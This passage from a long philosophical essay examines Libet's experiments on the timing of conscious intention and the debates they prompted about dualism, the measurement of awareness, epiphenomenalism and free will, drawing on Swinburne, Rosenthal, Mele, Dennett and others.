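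On the usual view of the brain, the patient should feel nothing, because no nerve signal can leave the slab. If the patient reported a sensation, Libet would conclude that the slab had contributed to experience through the field. The report would also be evidence that the field can act on the brain, since it would have had to affect the regions that produce speech.

A positive result would be remarkable, but it would need careful controls, because stray current could spread to connected tissue nearby or the surgeon could miss a few fibres. A negative result would be less informative, because a defender of the field theory could say that the isolated tissue was damaged or no longer awake. Nobody appears to have done the test.

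Libet also mentioned a 1947 experiment related to the electromagnetic version of the idea. Roger Sperry tested whether electrical fields in the cortex help coordinate movement by making many cuts through the cortex of monkeys, which should have disrupted such fields. The animals kept most of their coordination. This result counts against one kind of physical field but has little bearing on Libet's field, which he defined as something other than a physical field.

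### When a touch seems to happen

Libet, Eccles and their critics had already argued about timing and dualism before the experiment on intentions, in a dispute over the sense of touch. The dispute began when Libet found that cortical stimulation takes about half a second to produce a feeling of touch in patients who are awake during brain surgery. Libet et al. (1979) maintained that a similar delay applies to a single brief pulse on the skin, because the cortex has to remain active for some time after the pulse before the person feels it.

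Part of the evidence came from masking. When the experimenters started a train of pulses to the cortex a few hundred milliseconds after a pulse to the skin, the patient sometimes failed to report the skin pulse. Libet reasoned that if the cortical pulses could still prevent the experience that late, the experience had not yet occurred.

Yet people don't seem to feel touches half a second late. Libet et al. stimulated patients' cortex and skin and asked which sensation came first. If both sensations take about 500 ms to develop, a skin pulse delivered 200 ms after the start of cortical stimulation should be felt about 200 ms after the cortical sensation. Patients instead tended to report the skin sensation first.

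A second comparison, using the medial lemniscus, suggested why. This bundle of fibres carries touch signals to the cortex. Stimulation there also has to continue for some time before the patient feels anything, but each pulse produces a sharp early response in the cortex, much as a pulse on the skin does. Stimulating the surface of the cortex does not produce this response. When the experimenters started a train of pulses to the lemniscus and delivered a skin pulse at the same moment, patients tended to report the two sensations as simultaneous.

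Libet concluded that a touch becomes conscious late but seems to have happened early. In his account, the brain, or the mind, uses the sharp response, which arrives within about 25 ms of the skin pulse, to mark the time of the touch. He compared this backward referral in time to the way a person feels a touch on the hand, even though the brain activity that underlies the feeling is inside the head.

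In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the philosopher Karl Popper, Eccles used Libet's early results to support dualism. He argued that the self-conscious mind can shift an experience in time in a way that no process in the nervous system explains. Libet and his colleagues were more cautious, and thought that a mismatch between the timing of mental and neural events raised serious but not insurmountable difficulties for the identity theory.

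Patricia Churchland, a philosopher, disputed the evidence in 1981. She asked people to say "go" as soon as they felt a pulse on the skin, and they took about 360 ms on average, including the time to speak, which is hard to reconcile with a sensation that arrives after 500 ms. She also questioned the inference from masking, because the later stimulus might have erased the memory of a touch that the patient had already felt. Libet replied that people can respond to a stimulus before they become aware of it. For example, a runner leaves the blocks very soon after the gun fires and may become aware of the sound only later. Libet may be right, but then a quick verbal response is not evidence of when awareness began, and the delay is harder to test.

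In 1984 the philosopher Ted Honderich examined what Libet's conclusion meant. If the experience of touch occurs before the half-second of brain activity is complete, Libet must give up his claim that experience requires that half-second. If it occurs later and only seems early, it can coincide with its neural basis, which is compatible with the identity theory. An argument for dualism would have to use the early time for the experience and the late time for its neural basis, and the evidence doesn't support using both.

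The dispute depends on the distinction between when an experience occurs and when its object seems to occur. A camera might finish saving a picture at 12:05 and stamp it 12:00, when someone pressed the shutter, without anything travelling back in time. Similarly, an experience that occurs 500 ms after a touch can represent the touch as happening earlier. That earlier timing is part of the experience's content, and a physicalist can explain it as easily as a dualist can.

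The distinction creates a problem for Libet's later experiment. W is the time at which the urge seemed to the student to occur, which may not be when the student became aware of it. Libet corrected W by subtracting the students' average error in timing a skin pulse. But if he was right about touch, the students became conscious of each pulse hundreds of milliseconds after it arrived. Their error then measures how accurately they dated the pulse, not when they felt it, so subtracting it from W can't reveal when they felt the urge.

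If awareness of an urge lagged by half a second, as Libet thought awareness of a touch did, it could even come after the movement, leaving no time for a veto. Libet could reply that a touch has an external time, marked by a sharp response in the cortex, to which the brain can date the experience back, while an urge builds up gradually and has no such marker. That would explain why people don't date their urges back to the start of the RP, but it wouldn't show that they date them correctly. Rejecting the half-second delay, as Churchland did, avoids the problem but also gives up Libet's explanation of why awareness of an intention should be late.

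### Does the result refute dualism?

Skaggs calls Libet's experiment "a compelling refutation of dualism", though he is arguing against the idea that the mind operates the brain. Another kind of dualist can accept the result by adopting Eccles's hypothesis, and a reader of Skaggs's post suggested a simpler way. Substance dualists, who believe that the mind is a separate thing from the body, can agree that unconscious processing in the visual cortex largely determines what the non-physical mind sees. They can also say that unconscious brain activity influences decisions by shaping what the mind comes to want. Dualists would still need to explain how the mind and body interact, but they faced that problem before Libet.

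Another reader pointed out that epiphenomenalists accept the same account of physical events as physicalists. Skaggs agreed, and also criticized property dualism, the view that mental properties are non-physical even if only one kind of thing has them. He thinks that most versions violate Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than an explanation needs, and therefore cannot be refuted scientifically. This objection is about unnecessary assumptions, so it would be just as strong if Libet had found that W came before the brain activity.

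The dualist philosopher Richard Swinburne expects brain activity to precede the conscious intention in Libet's task. His *Précis of Mind, Brain, and Free Will* defends substance dualism and a libertarian account of free will, on which people are not always fully caused to form their intentions. But he thinks some intentions do have prior causes, and in *Dualism and the Determination of Action* (2011) he says the brain probably determined the intentions of Libet's students. They had no belief that one moment was better than another for moving a hand, so they moved when they felt like it. Such a desire, he writes, is "like an itch", and presumably has a direct cause in the brain. He allows that neuroscientists might one day predict these movements with complete success.

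Swinburne holds that when a person has one strongest desire and no belief that counts against it, that desire settles what they will intend. He places undetermined choice in cases where the relative strengths of desires and beliefs cannot settle the matter, either because competing desires or beliefs about what is good are equally strong, or because the person most wants to do one thing and believes another to be best. He argues that nobody could gather enough evidence to predict such decisions reliably. A voter may be weighing policies, a dislike of one candidate and a wish to vote as their parents did, and no other voter has ever been in exactly that state of mind. Neuroscientists would need a general formula for how strongly each consideration counts, and he thinks there isn't one.

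Swinburne accepts that unpredictable decisions could still have causes. He argues that some don't, because in difficult choices it seems to people that they choose without being caused to, and things are probably as they seem unless there is evidence against it. But the students in Libet's experiment described their urges as coming out of nowhere, and Swinburne still assumes that those urges had causes in the brain. He can say that an urge happens to a person while a decision is something the person does, but in either case, failing to notice a cause is poor evidence that there is none.

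According to Libet's students themselves, an earlier brain event does not rule out a causal role for the intention. Swinburne's *The Implausibility of the Causal Closure of the Physical* (2019) sets out two possible sequences. In the epiphenomenalist's sequence, early brain activity produces both the intention and the movement. In the other, the early activity causes the intention, which causes the later brain events that move the hand. The RP, W and the movement come in the same order in both. Swinburne says that research in Libet's tradition is nowhere near attempting to show that the intention was not needed.

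Swinburne also argues that nobody could use Libet's method to show that mental events never cause physical events. The experimenter relies on the student's report to learn when an intention occurred. Swinburne thinks the experimenter is justified in believing that report only on the assumption that an intention to tell the truth caused the student's words. That would be a mental event causing a physical one, which the conclusion denies.

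An epiphenomenalist can answer that a report may be reliable even if the experience did not cause it. If the same brain activity produced both the feeling of wanting to move and the later report, the two would match, just as two station clocks agree because one signal drives both. Swinburne accepts something like this for reports of physical events, where light from an event could affect a witness's brain and lead to a true statement without any conscious step, but he thinks reports of conscious events need more. The epiphenomenalist must still explain how anyone knows that the brain activity behind a report comes with the right experience, but this objection is weaker than the charge of self-contradiction.

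Swinburne's argument has a narrower target than the timing argument. He grants that experiments like Libet's might show that intentions do not cause some kinds of movement, including the ones Libet studied, as long as intentions do cause speech. A physicalist can also accept his point about testimony, because an intention to tell the truth can cause speech if the intention is itself brain activity.

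Libertarians about free will don't have to be dualists. The philosopher Mark Balaguer, in *Free will determinism and epiphenomenalism*, assumes that decisions are physical events, presumably neural ones. It is then a scientific question whether earlier events determine decisions and whether decisions have effects. He finds no good scientific reason to believe that decisions are determined or epiphenomenal in a way that would rule out free will. Fischborn similarly thinks that neuroscientists might one day find evidence against free will as libertarians understand it, but that experiments like Libet's don't provide any.

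Balaguer's libertarianism centres on what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for two or more options, has no view about which is best and chooses without settling that question. His view requires some of these choices to be undetermined when they are made. Relevant brain activity can come first, since a neural process could lead up to a choice without fixing which option the person takes. An experiment would threaten this view if it showed that earlier activity, together with the laws of nature, settled which option the person took. Libet's students had only one movement to make and chose only when to make it, so finding a readiness potential before movement in the average of each series could not show this.

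## Having an intention and being aware of it

Premise 3 of the timing argument is that the students' intentions began at W, the reported time of wanting to move. Dualists and physicalists can both accept this even if they disagree about what caused the intentions. But Libet asked his students when they first became *aware* of wanting to move, and people don't always notice a want or an intention as soon as it begins. A guest at a party may spend a minute looking for their coat before realising that they intend to leave.

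### Two meanings of "conscious intention"

In a response published with Libet's 1985 article, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick pointed out that the phrase "conscious intention" can mean either an intention that a person is aware of or the awareness itself. These may begin at different times. A student might start to intend a wrist movement 500 ms before making it and become aware of the intention only 200 ms before, in which case an accurate W would be 200 ms.

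If "conscious intention" means awareness of the intention, Libet measured the right thing, but his conclusion is only that this awareness does not initiate the movement. If it means the intention itself, W (the reported time of awareness) shows that the intention had begun by then, but not how much earlier. Someone who notices at noon that it is raining hasn't found out when the rain started. An intention that began with the readiness potential (RP), or even before it, would fit everything Libet recorded.

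In their 1983 paper, Libet and colleagues describe W as the time when the subjective experience of "wanting" or intending to act appears. This experience could be the intending itself or the noticing that one intends, an ambiguity that their wording makes easy to miss. Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, reports that critics have often raised this point. He describes the intention as a first-order mental state and the awareness of it as a second-order one, and notes that if W dates only the awareness, Libet has not established that the brain activity came before the intention.

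Arthur Danto, in his own response to the 1985 article, proposed more specifically that the intention includes the brain process that leads up to awareness. The student's intention would then begin at about the same time as the RP, and W would mark when a process already under way became conscious. On this proposal, it is a mistake to ask whether the brain process or the intention started the movement, because the brain process is the first part of the intention.

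Van Gulick only needs to show that Libet did not date the intention, but Danto also needs a reason to call the early brain activity part of the intention. The activity could instead be a cause of it, just as warming causes water to boil but is not the first stage of boiling. An intention to flex now normally commits a person to flexing and leads to the movement unless something intervenes. If the early activity already does this, Danto's description is reasonable. If similar activity often fades without a movement, it is better to call it a cause of the intention. Libet's equipment kept only recordings that ended in a movement, so his data cannot show how often the activity fades without one.

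### Rosenthal's higher-order theory

The philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order theory of consciousness makes a delay before W unsurprising. On this theory, any mental state becomes conscious only when the person has a suitable thought about it, roughly "I am in this state". The thought must seem to arise directly. If someone works out from a friend's remarks that they must be angry, that thought doesn't by itself make the anger conscious. The higher-order thought is usually not conscious either, since that would take a further thought about it.

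*The Timing of Conscious States* (Rosenthal, 2002) applies this theory to Libet's results. It uses "volition" for the mental state that leads to a voluntary act. According to the theory, a student's volition to flex and the student's thought about that volition are different states. If the volition helps to cause the thought, the thought comes later, because causal processes in the brain take time. The student's report of wanting to move expresses the thought, so W should fall some time after the volition began.

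The theory does not predict the length of the delay. A gap of 20 ms or 600 ms would fit it as well as 350 ms. It doesn't strictly require a delay, since an earlier brain event could produce the volition and the thought at the same moment. Libet's result is therefore weak evidence for higher-order theories in particular. But it does fit them, and anyone who accepts such a theory can say that the volition that caused the movement began unconsciously and became conscious before the movement occurred.

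The theory may also explain why people find the result surprising. Rosenthal, quoted by Ota, writes that "we typically experience those conscious volitions themselves as uncaused". People have no suitable thoughts about the brain events that produce their volitions, so the volitions seem uncaused. Because people are aware of no cause, they can easily come to believe that there is none.

Some mental states are hard to separate from awareness. An itch that nobody feels doesn't seem to be an itch, and the same may be true of an urge. Rosenthal's side can point to a headache that someone stops noticing during an exciting film and notices again at the end. Many people would say the headache lasted throughout, though others would say it stopped and came back. Intentions are easier to separate from awareness, since a driver deep in conversation can change gear intentionally without thinking about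 the intention. If the students were reporting urges, which are feelings, it is less certain that what they reported could have existed for a third of a second before they noticed it.

### Whether this makes the cause unconscious

Suppose that a volition initiated the student's movement 550 ms before it occurred, and that the student became aware of the volition 200 ms before the movement. The student was then unaware of the volition when it initiated the movement. The movement therefore had an unconscious cause, as Libet claimed, even if we call that cause an intention.

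Van Gulick, Danto and Rosenthal can say that an intention of which the student became conscious started the movement, but not that it did so because it was conscious. Similarly, if a famous novelist wrote her first book at nineteen, before anyone had heard of her, we can say that a famous novelist wrote it, although her fame had nothing to do with it.

If the critics are right, the student's own intention started the movement and the student noticed it late. This is less alarming than the usual summary of Libet's result, on which the brain starts the movement and the person's intention comes afterwards. Rosenthal thinks that noticing the intention late does not make the student less free. Ota quotes his view that there is "no difference in respect of freedom between conscious and nonconscious volitions", since the conscious ones differ only in that people are conscious of them.

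Velmans reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing three senses in which a mental process can be conscious. A person may be conscious of the process, the process may result in a conscious experience, or consciousness may affect how the process runs. Someone reading a sentence is conscious of the words and perhaps of understanding them, but not of the processing that turns marks on the page into words. Velmans thinks that in voluntary acts, too, people have limited insight into the processes that result in their experiences of wishing and deciding, and that these experiences do not carry out the processes.

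Velmans nevertheless counts the student's movement as voluntary, because he thinks the student, as an agent, includes unconscious and preconscious processes as well as a conscious sense of self. Those processes select among the available options according to the person's needs and goals, unlike the processes behind a Parkinson's tremor. He adds that the act feels voluntary, and that conscious experience usually gives a reasonably accurate picture of what is going on. The appeal to feeling is the weaker part of his case, because Libet's result is a reason to doubt that people experience their own agency accurately.

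Ota raises this doubt. He leaves aside whether acts with unconscious causes can be free in some sense, and argues that if Libet's order of events is right, they are "not freely willed in the way we experience them". People experience their will as the source of the act, but on this account earlier brain activity triggers it. Libet likewise described his finding as contrary to each person's introspective feeling of consciously initiating such acts.

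This argument depends on what the experience of acting includes. Someone who switches on a lamp doesn't see a power station, but that doesn't mean they see that there isn't one. If the students just didn't experience any cause of their volitions, discovering a cause doesn't show that their experience was wrong. Ota needs the stronger claim that people experience their will as having no such cause. Descartes and several more recent philosophers have described their experience in similar terms, but they were defending theories of free will, and it is hard to know how much those theories shaped their descriptions.

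A further question is whether a volition has different effects once it becomes conscious. Rosenthal (2008) doubts that conscious states have much function that nonconscious versions of the same states lack. Seli, in *The Causal Role of State Consciousness*, also starts from a higher-order theory but argues that a state's being conscious makes a causal difference that benefits the creature. One can therefore accept that awareness comes late without having to conclude that it is useless.

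### Intentions that build up gradually

An intention may also grow over several hundred milliseconds, with no sharp beginning for a student to notice. Lawrence Marks, a psychologist who studied how people detect sensations, raised this possibility in 1985. He suggested that people might detect their own intentions the way they detect a tone that slowly grows louder from silence. A listener says "now" once the tone's loudness passes some threshold, so the time of the answer depends on both the tone and the threshold.

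Suppose the strength of an intention rises steadily from 0 to 100, starting 550 ms before the muscle becomes active and reaching 100 at 50 ms before. It gains one unit every 5 ms, so a student whose threshold for noticing the intention is θ notices it 550 − 5θ ms before the muscle becomes active.

| Threshold | Strength starts to rise (ms before movement) | W (ms before movement) | Gap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
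| 20 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| 70 | 550 | 200 | 350 |
| 90 | 550 | 100 | 450 |

A threshold of 70 gives Libet's main figures, although in this example the intention starts to form at the same time as the RP. Lowering the threshold to 20 makes W 250 ms earlier, even though the intention is the same in every row.

A careful student has good reason to use a high threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes W late. Suppose that background activity also fluctuates at random around zero, with a standard deviation of 20 units and a fresh value every 100 ms. A five-second wait then contains 50 values. About 16 per cent of them will exceed 20 by chance, so a student with a threshold of 20 would notice about eight intentions that were not there. With a threshold of 70, false alarms would occur in fewer than one wait in 80.

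The threshold could be the strength at which the student becomes aware of the intention. W would then date the awareness correctly but come 350 ms after the intention started to form. Or the student might be dimly aware of the intention much earlier but wait to be sure before counting it, and W would then be too late even for the awareness. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele (2018) calls what such experiments measure "report-level" awareness, because the only evidence of awareness is what participants report after they have moved. These reports could miss fainter awareness.

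How much the threshold matters depends on how quickly the intention grows. If it went from 0 to 100 in 50 ms, raising the threshold from 20 to 90 would move W by only 35 ms. If people notice nothing below the threshold, even a gradual build-up will seem sudden, so the sudden urges in the type II series don't show that the rise is steep.

A defender of Libet can question whether a state with a strength of 5 or 10 is an intention. Perhaps the state doesn't commit the student to moving until its strength reaches 70. In that case, the intention begins at W, and the earlier activity was the process of forming it. Marks's model shows that W could differ from the start of the intention, but we still need an account of how strong the state must be to count as an intention.

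The neuroscientist James Ringo suggested that subjects might report when a rising urge reached its peak. If the urge peaked 200 ms before the movement, W would be 200 ms even if the subject had been aware of the urge growing for some time. This would weaken the timing argument more than Van Gulick's ambiguity does, because Van Gulick allows that W may accurately mark when awareness began, whereas on Ringo's suggestion awareness could have begun with the RP.

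The students were told to report when they *first* became aware of wanting to move, so a student who reported the peak would have misunderstood the task. The mistake would be understandable, since a peak is easier to match with a clock position than a faint beginning. Ringo's suggestion is a guess about what the students did, and experimenters have since tested the accuracy of W in several ways.

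### Whether there is an exact moment of awareness

Marks and Ringo doubt that W gives the right moment, but still assume that there is one. In a 1992 article, "Time and the observer", Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that there may be no exact moment at which something becomes conscious. Different regions of the brain process different features of an event at different times, and often revise the results. If Cartesian materialism were true, awareness would instead begin when information reached one particular place in the brain.

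One of their main examples is a visual illusion. A red spot appears briefly on a screen, and then a green spot appears a short distance away. Observers report a single spot that moves and turns from red to green about halfway across. They cannot have seen the change to green before the green spot appeared, so the brain must have filled in the middle of the movement afterwards.

The brain may delay the whole experience until it has processed the green spot, so that the observer experiences a moving spot. Or the observer may experience two stationary spots, and the brain may immediately replace the memory with one of movement. The observer would give the same report in both cases and would notice no difference. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that brain recordings would not show which explanation is right either, because both are compatible with the same brain events at the same times. The explanations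 differ only over whether the revision happened before or after the experience, and Dennett and Kinsbourne think that there is no fact about this for such short intervals. Libet and Patricia Churchland had the same kind of dispute over whether a later pulse prevented a feeling of touch or erased the memory of it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the brain to the British Empire at the end of the War of 1812. Diplomats signed a peace treaty in Belgium in December 1814, but British and American soldiers fought at New Orleans two weeks later because the news had not reached them. A historian could find out when each official heard about the treaty, but there is no exact day on which "the British Empire" heard about it.

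If they are right, the brain processes the urge and the spot's position on the clock in different places and over different periods, and there is no instant at which the urge entered consciousness alongside a particular clock position. W is then a judgment the student's brain makes about the order of events. Premise 3 would have to refer to a rough interval.

Libet's order could hold even if awareness has no exact onset. If awareness of wanting to move arose somewhere between 300 and 100 ms before the movement, it still came after an RP that began at 550 ms. Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument threatens the order only if the blurred interval is about as long as the gap between RP onset and awareness. They have in mind intervals of up to a few hundred milliseconds, which is close to the 350 ms gap for type II RPs but well short of the 800 ms gap for type I.

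Their claim that no fact separates the two stories is also controversial. Someone with a well-supported theory of which brain processes are conscious could use it to decide whether the observer ever experienced two stationary spots, but no such theory is generally accepted.

### Whether W dates an intention at all

The students mostly called what they were timing "wanting" or an "urge", not an intention or a decision. Mele has long argued that these words describe different states. A dieter can want a second slice of cake and also want to refuse it, but can't knowingly intend to do both, because to intend something is to be settled on doing it. An urge is a felt want, and people often have urges they never intend to act on.

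Mele defines deciding as a momentary act of forming an intention, which people perform when they are uncertain about what to do. When he reaches his office door in the morning, he isn't uncertain, so he acquires an intention to unlock it and does so without making a decision. On these definitions, a student could feel an urge to flex without intending to, or intend to flex without having decided to.

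Libet's students sometimes suppressed an urge to flex, and those urges apparently never became intentions. If W is usually the time of an urge, the intention to flex may have come later, perhaps 100 ms before the movement. The RP would then not necessarily mean that the brain had already decided, but the gap between the start of the RP and the conscious intention would be even longer.

Other philosophers doubt that an ordinary voluntary movement involves any inner event that W could be the time of. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that an act is voluntary because an act of will, or "volition", precedes it. He argued that if volitions preceded everything people do voluntarily, people should be able to describe them and say how many they had performed that morning. Reciting "Little Miss Muffet" backwards is certainly voluntary, but when Ryle asks how many acts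 of will it takes, nobody knows how to answer.

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. People don't usually notice a feeling of willing when they raise an arm to reach a shelf, which counts against the answer that such a feeling is left over. Wittgenstein suggested that the absence of surprise is a better mark of voluntary movement, since a person would be astonished if their arm rose by itself.

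The neurologist Parashkev Nachev and the philosopher Peter Hacker have developed this criticism with Libet's experiment in mind. They hold that an act is voluntary if the person has two-way control over it, meaning the power to do it or to refrain. A felt urge is neither necessary nor sufficient for an act to be voluntary. People feel an urge before they sneeze, but that does not make the sneeze voluntary. Similarly, a drinker's feelings before each sip would be a poor guide to whether they have control over their drinking. A better test would be to offer them a glass of wine on several occasions and see how often they manage to refuse.

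On this view, Libet's task was unusual because it required students to wait for an urge and then act on it, which most voluntary acts don't involve. Mele describes a driver, Filomena, who presses the accelerator when a traffic light turns green. The story doesn't mention any urge or moment of decision, but of the 202 people he and Thomas Nadelhoffer surveyed, about 97 per cent agreed that she pressed the pedal intentionally and 94 per cent that she intended to.

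The students nevertheless gave orderly answers, and on average the time they gave for first wanting to move was well before the movement. This suggests they were reporting something, and Ryle's argument does not show that they felt nothing. But people can often produce an answer when an experimenter insists on one, and asking them when the wanting began may lead them to pick out an experience they would otherwise have ignored or not had.

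The argument also doesn't show that intentions don't help cause movements. Ryle and Wittgenstein were attacking the idea of inner acts that people supposedly perform and feel. The intention that Mele acquires at his office door needn't be felt, and it may still lead him to turn the key. If many intentions are like this, W doesn't measure when they occur, and the fact that an urge came late in Libet's laboratory is not evidence that they come too late to cause movements.

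Nachev and Hacker's test is difficult to apply to the movements Libet studied. A student who can usually refrain from flexing has two-way control in general. To show that the student still had this control after the RP began, an experimenter would have to detect the RP on a single occasion and find out, within half a second, whether the student could keep still.

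## Must awareness cause the movement?

If people can have an intention before they notice it, the intention may also start to affect their movements before they notice it. Awareness that arrives 350 ms after the start of the readiness potential (RP) would then reveal little about what the intention did. It might still matter whether the awareness did anything, depending on which of these claims someone wants to defend:

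- The intention causes the movement.
- The intention causes the movement because it is conscious.
- Awareness of the intention is a further cause of the movement.

Suppose a cook intends to salt the soup and reaches for the salt. She might have reached for it in the same way if she had been absorbed in a radio play and hadn't noticed her intention. If so, her intention caused the movement, but her awareness of it made no difference. Alternatively, intentions like hers might guide a hand only when they are conscious. Or the cook might notice that she is about to add salt, check whether she has already done so, and carry on because she hasn't. Her awareness then contributes something that the intention alone did not.

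On Rosenthal's theory, an intention is conscious only if the person has a suitable thought about it, so any effect an intention has because it is conscious would come from that thought. If awareness is instead part of the intention, there is no second state that could be another cause.

The timing argument concludes that the conscious intention does not initiate the act. W (the reported time of wanting to move) dates the awareness at best, so it bears mainly on whether awareness is a further cause, though the conclusion is easily read as denying all three claims. Even the claim that awareness is a further cause doesn't require awareness to precede the RP, because a cause of the movement only has to come before the movement.

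### What agency and responsibility require

Ordinary thinking seems to include all three claims. Velmans (2002) writes in *How Could Conscious Experiences Affect Brains?* that people take for granted that they consciously control some of their actions, and that the conscious mind exercises this control. Hohwy (2004) describes in *The Experience of Mental Causation* a very firm belief that our distinctly mental properties help produce our behaviour.

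People don't apply this to every movement, though. The footballer Tiffany Milbrett scored a late equaliser in the final of the 2000 Olympics and said afterwards, "I had no thoughts. My body just did what it did." Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, uses her as an example of someone who trains so that she can act without consciously willing each movement. He thinks athletes still feel responsible for such actions because the actions fit plans they have consciously made. On his account, free will requires that conscious deliberation affects what people do and that they consciously control *some* of their actions.

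According to causal theories of action, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. Someone who raises an arm because they intend to ask a question acts intentionally, but someone whose arm moves during sleep does not. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes these mental states as conscious. But Donald Davidson's classic version requires only that a desire and a belief cause the action, and a person can have both without attending to either.

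The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like this one from the same review. Bill hides in a tree, intending to shoot Joe. His wish to kill Joe makes him so nervous that he trembles, falls and shoots Joe by accident. Bill's mental state caused the outcome he wanted, but he had no control over the shot, so he did not shoot Joe intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain and have struggled to say in general what makes a chain deviant. The difficulty concerns how the intention leads to the movement, and the theory allows the intention itself to have earlier causes.

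On responsibility, the review says legal systems assume that people can alter their actions and that those actions result from conscious intentions they endorse. It adds that courts judge the culpable action as a whole and care little about the particular bodily movement. A jury in a poisoning trial, for example, considers whether the defendant meant to kill, not whether awareness of an urge caused the final wrist movement. Schlosser requires less for responsibility. He thinks responsiveness to reasons may be enough, whatever unconscious events precede a person's decisions.

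Mele points out that a drunk driver can be responsible for killing someone even though the driver did not freely lose control of the car. Philosophers commonly assume only that a being who *never* has free will is not responsible for anything. Responsibility in general is therefore under threat only if conscious intentions are never effective.

### Chains and common causes

In one of the two sequences that Swinburne describes, the early brain activity behind the RP causes the intention, which then causes the movement. According to Mele, the neuroscientist Susan Pockett and the psychologist Henry Roediger and his colleagues reason instead that conscious intentions to flex cannot be among the causes of flexing, because unconscious brain events cause the intentions. He compares this to arguing that, because someone lit the fuse, the burning fuse cannot make a firecracker explode. If the fuse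 had gone out halfway, the firecracker would not have exploded.

In Swinburne's other sequence, the early activity causes both the intention and the movement, and the intention does not influence the movement. Similarly, a drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and a storm, but the barometer does not influence the storm. The psychologist Daniel Wegner took Libet's results to suggest that conscious will might be "a loose end" of this kind.

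Alternatively, the early activity might cause an intention that causes both the movement and the awareness of intending, with the awareness arising a little after the intention. The awareness would then play no part in causing the movement. Rosenthal's account of Libet's students fits this structure, although he need not say that the awareness has no effects at all.

The order of events can be the same in all these structures, so it cannot show which is correct. Conditional probabilities could help. Suppose that researchers can detect individual occurrences of both the early activity and conscious intentions. They divide a long session into five-second stretches, half of which contain the early activity. A conscious intention occurs in 80 per cent of the stretches with early activity and 10 per cent of those without it. The table gives invented probabilities of a movement.

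| What the stretch contains | Probability of movement if there is a chain | Probability of movement if there is a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early activity and conscious intention | 90% | 74% |
| Early activity, no conscious intention | 10% | 74% |
| Conscious intention, no early activity | 90% | 18% |
| Neither | 10% | 18% |

Researchers who looked only at early activity and movement could not tell the two cases apart. In both, people move in 74 per cent of the stretches with early activity and 18 per cent of those without it. A correlation between intention and movement would not show that the intention causes the movement either. In the common-cause case, people move in about 68 per cent of the stretches with a conscious intention and 28 per cent of those without one, even though the intention has no effect.

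The two cases differ sharply when early brain activity occurs without a conscious intention. In a causal chain, movement is then rare because the early activity produces it only through the intention. Statisticians say that the intention "screens off" the early activity, meaning that once researchers know whether there was an intention, knowing about the early activity does not improve their predictions of movement. If the early activity is instead a common cause of both the intention and the movement, it screens off the intention.

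Libet could not have filled in such a table because every recording from his main experiment ended in a movement that the student reported wanting to make. He therefore had no comparable record of early activity without a conscious intention.

Even a complete table could mislead, because an unrecorded brain event might produce both the intention and the movement, which would look like a chain in the data. A better test would change the intention and leave the early activity alone. With these numbers, if there is a chain, producing an intention in every stretch would raise the rate of movement to 90 per cent, and preventing all intentions would lower it to 10 per cent. If there is a common cause, the rate would be 46 per cent either way. Some experiments try to change people's intentions, but none has this much control over the brain.

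### Mele's version of the sceptical argument

Sceptics about free will often rely on a claim about decisions as well as a claim about initiation. Mele reconstructs their reasoning as follows, slightly reworded here:

1. In Libet-style experiments, participants make all the decisions that the experimenters study unconsciously.
2. So people probably make all their decisions to act unconsciously.
3. A person makes a decision freely only if they make it consciously.
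4. So people probably make no decisions to act freely.

Mele rejects the opening premise in earlier work, where he argues that the data do not show that the decision occurs 550 ms before the movement and that W is a poor guide to when awareness began. His 2018 article focuses on the generalisation from these experiments to all decisions. Libet's students had no reason to prefer one moment to another, and the instruction to be spontaneous made it pointless to think about the choice. Mele compares this to taking a can of tomato soup from a supermarket shelf of identical cans, where some automatic process may make the selection. People deciding whether to accept a job or cheat on their taxes are rarely indifferent, and they often reason consciously first. He likens the generalisation to studying Donald Trump's golf courses, finding a portrait of Trump in each, and concluding that every golf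 course has one.

Schlosser explains that Libet generalised because he thought every decision, however careful, must eventually affect the brain mechanisms that start movements. If unconscious activity controls those mechanisms, even careful decisions depend on it to produce movement.

This supports a conclusion about the last stage of action, but it does not show that people make careful decisions unconsciously. Someone might spend an hour deciding to resign and then press "send" without consciously deciding when to press it. How much such earlier decisions help is a separate question. Schlosser also points to later experiments in which participants chose between actions, which extend the problem beyond the timing of a single movement.

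### Two kinds of epiphenomenalism

Mele distinguishes two views that writers on Libet tend to treat as one. Philosophical epiphenomenalism is the general view that mental events have physical causes but no physical effects. Scientific epiphenomenalism, as he defines it, holds that neither proximal intentions (intentions to do something now) nor their physical correlates are among the causes of the movements people intend.

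Either view could be true without the other. If the brain activity correlated with an intention moves the hand but the intention itself has no effect, philosophical epiphenomenalism could be true, but scientific epiphenomenalism would be false. If the intention and its correlate don't affect the hand but enable the person to say "I meant to do that", scientific epiphenomenalism could still be true, but philosophical epiphenomenalism would be false because speaking is a physical event.

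Wegner compares the experience of will to a compass reading, which gives a ship's crew useful information but does not steer the ship. Mele points out that a compass reading has an effect on anyone it alerts. Similarly, if the experience of will leads a person to say "I meant to do that", it has helped to cause a physical event. So when Wegner calls the experience an epiphenomenon, he can't mean what philosophers usually mean, which is something that has no physical effects.

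Experiments can in principle show whether the physical correlates of intentions help to cause movements. Mele thinks no experiment could show that the correlates help to cause movements but the intentions do not, because researchers cannot separate an intention from its physical correlate to test each alone. Philosophers can argue about that possibility, but Libet's data cannot support it.

### Wegner's case

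Wegner (2004), in *Précis of The illusion of conscious will*, treats the experience of will as a conclusion that people draw about themselves. They feel that they caused an action when a thought that fits the action comes to mind just before it and no other cause is obvious. On this theory, the experience does not reveal how the action came about.

Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this by having a participant and a confederate of the experimenters share a computer mouse to move a cursor among about fifty small objects on a screen. Sometimes the confederate forced the cursor to stop on an object whose name the participant had just heard through headphones. Although the confederate had caused these stops, participants on average rated them as more "intended" than stops on other objects.

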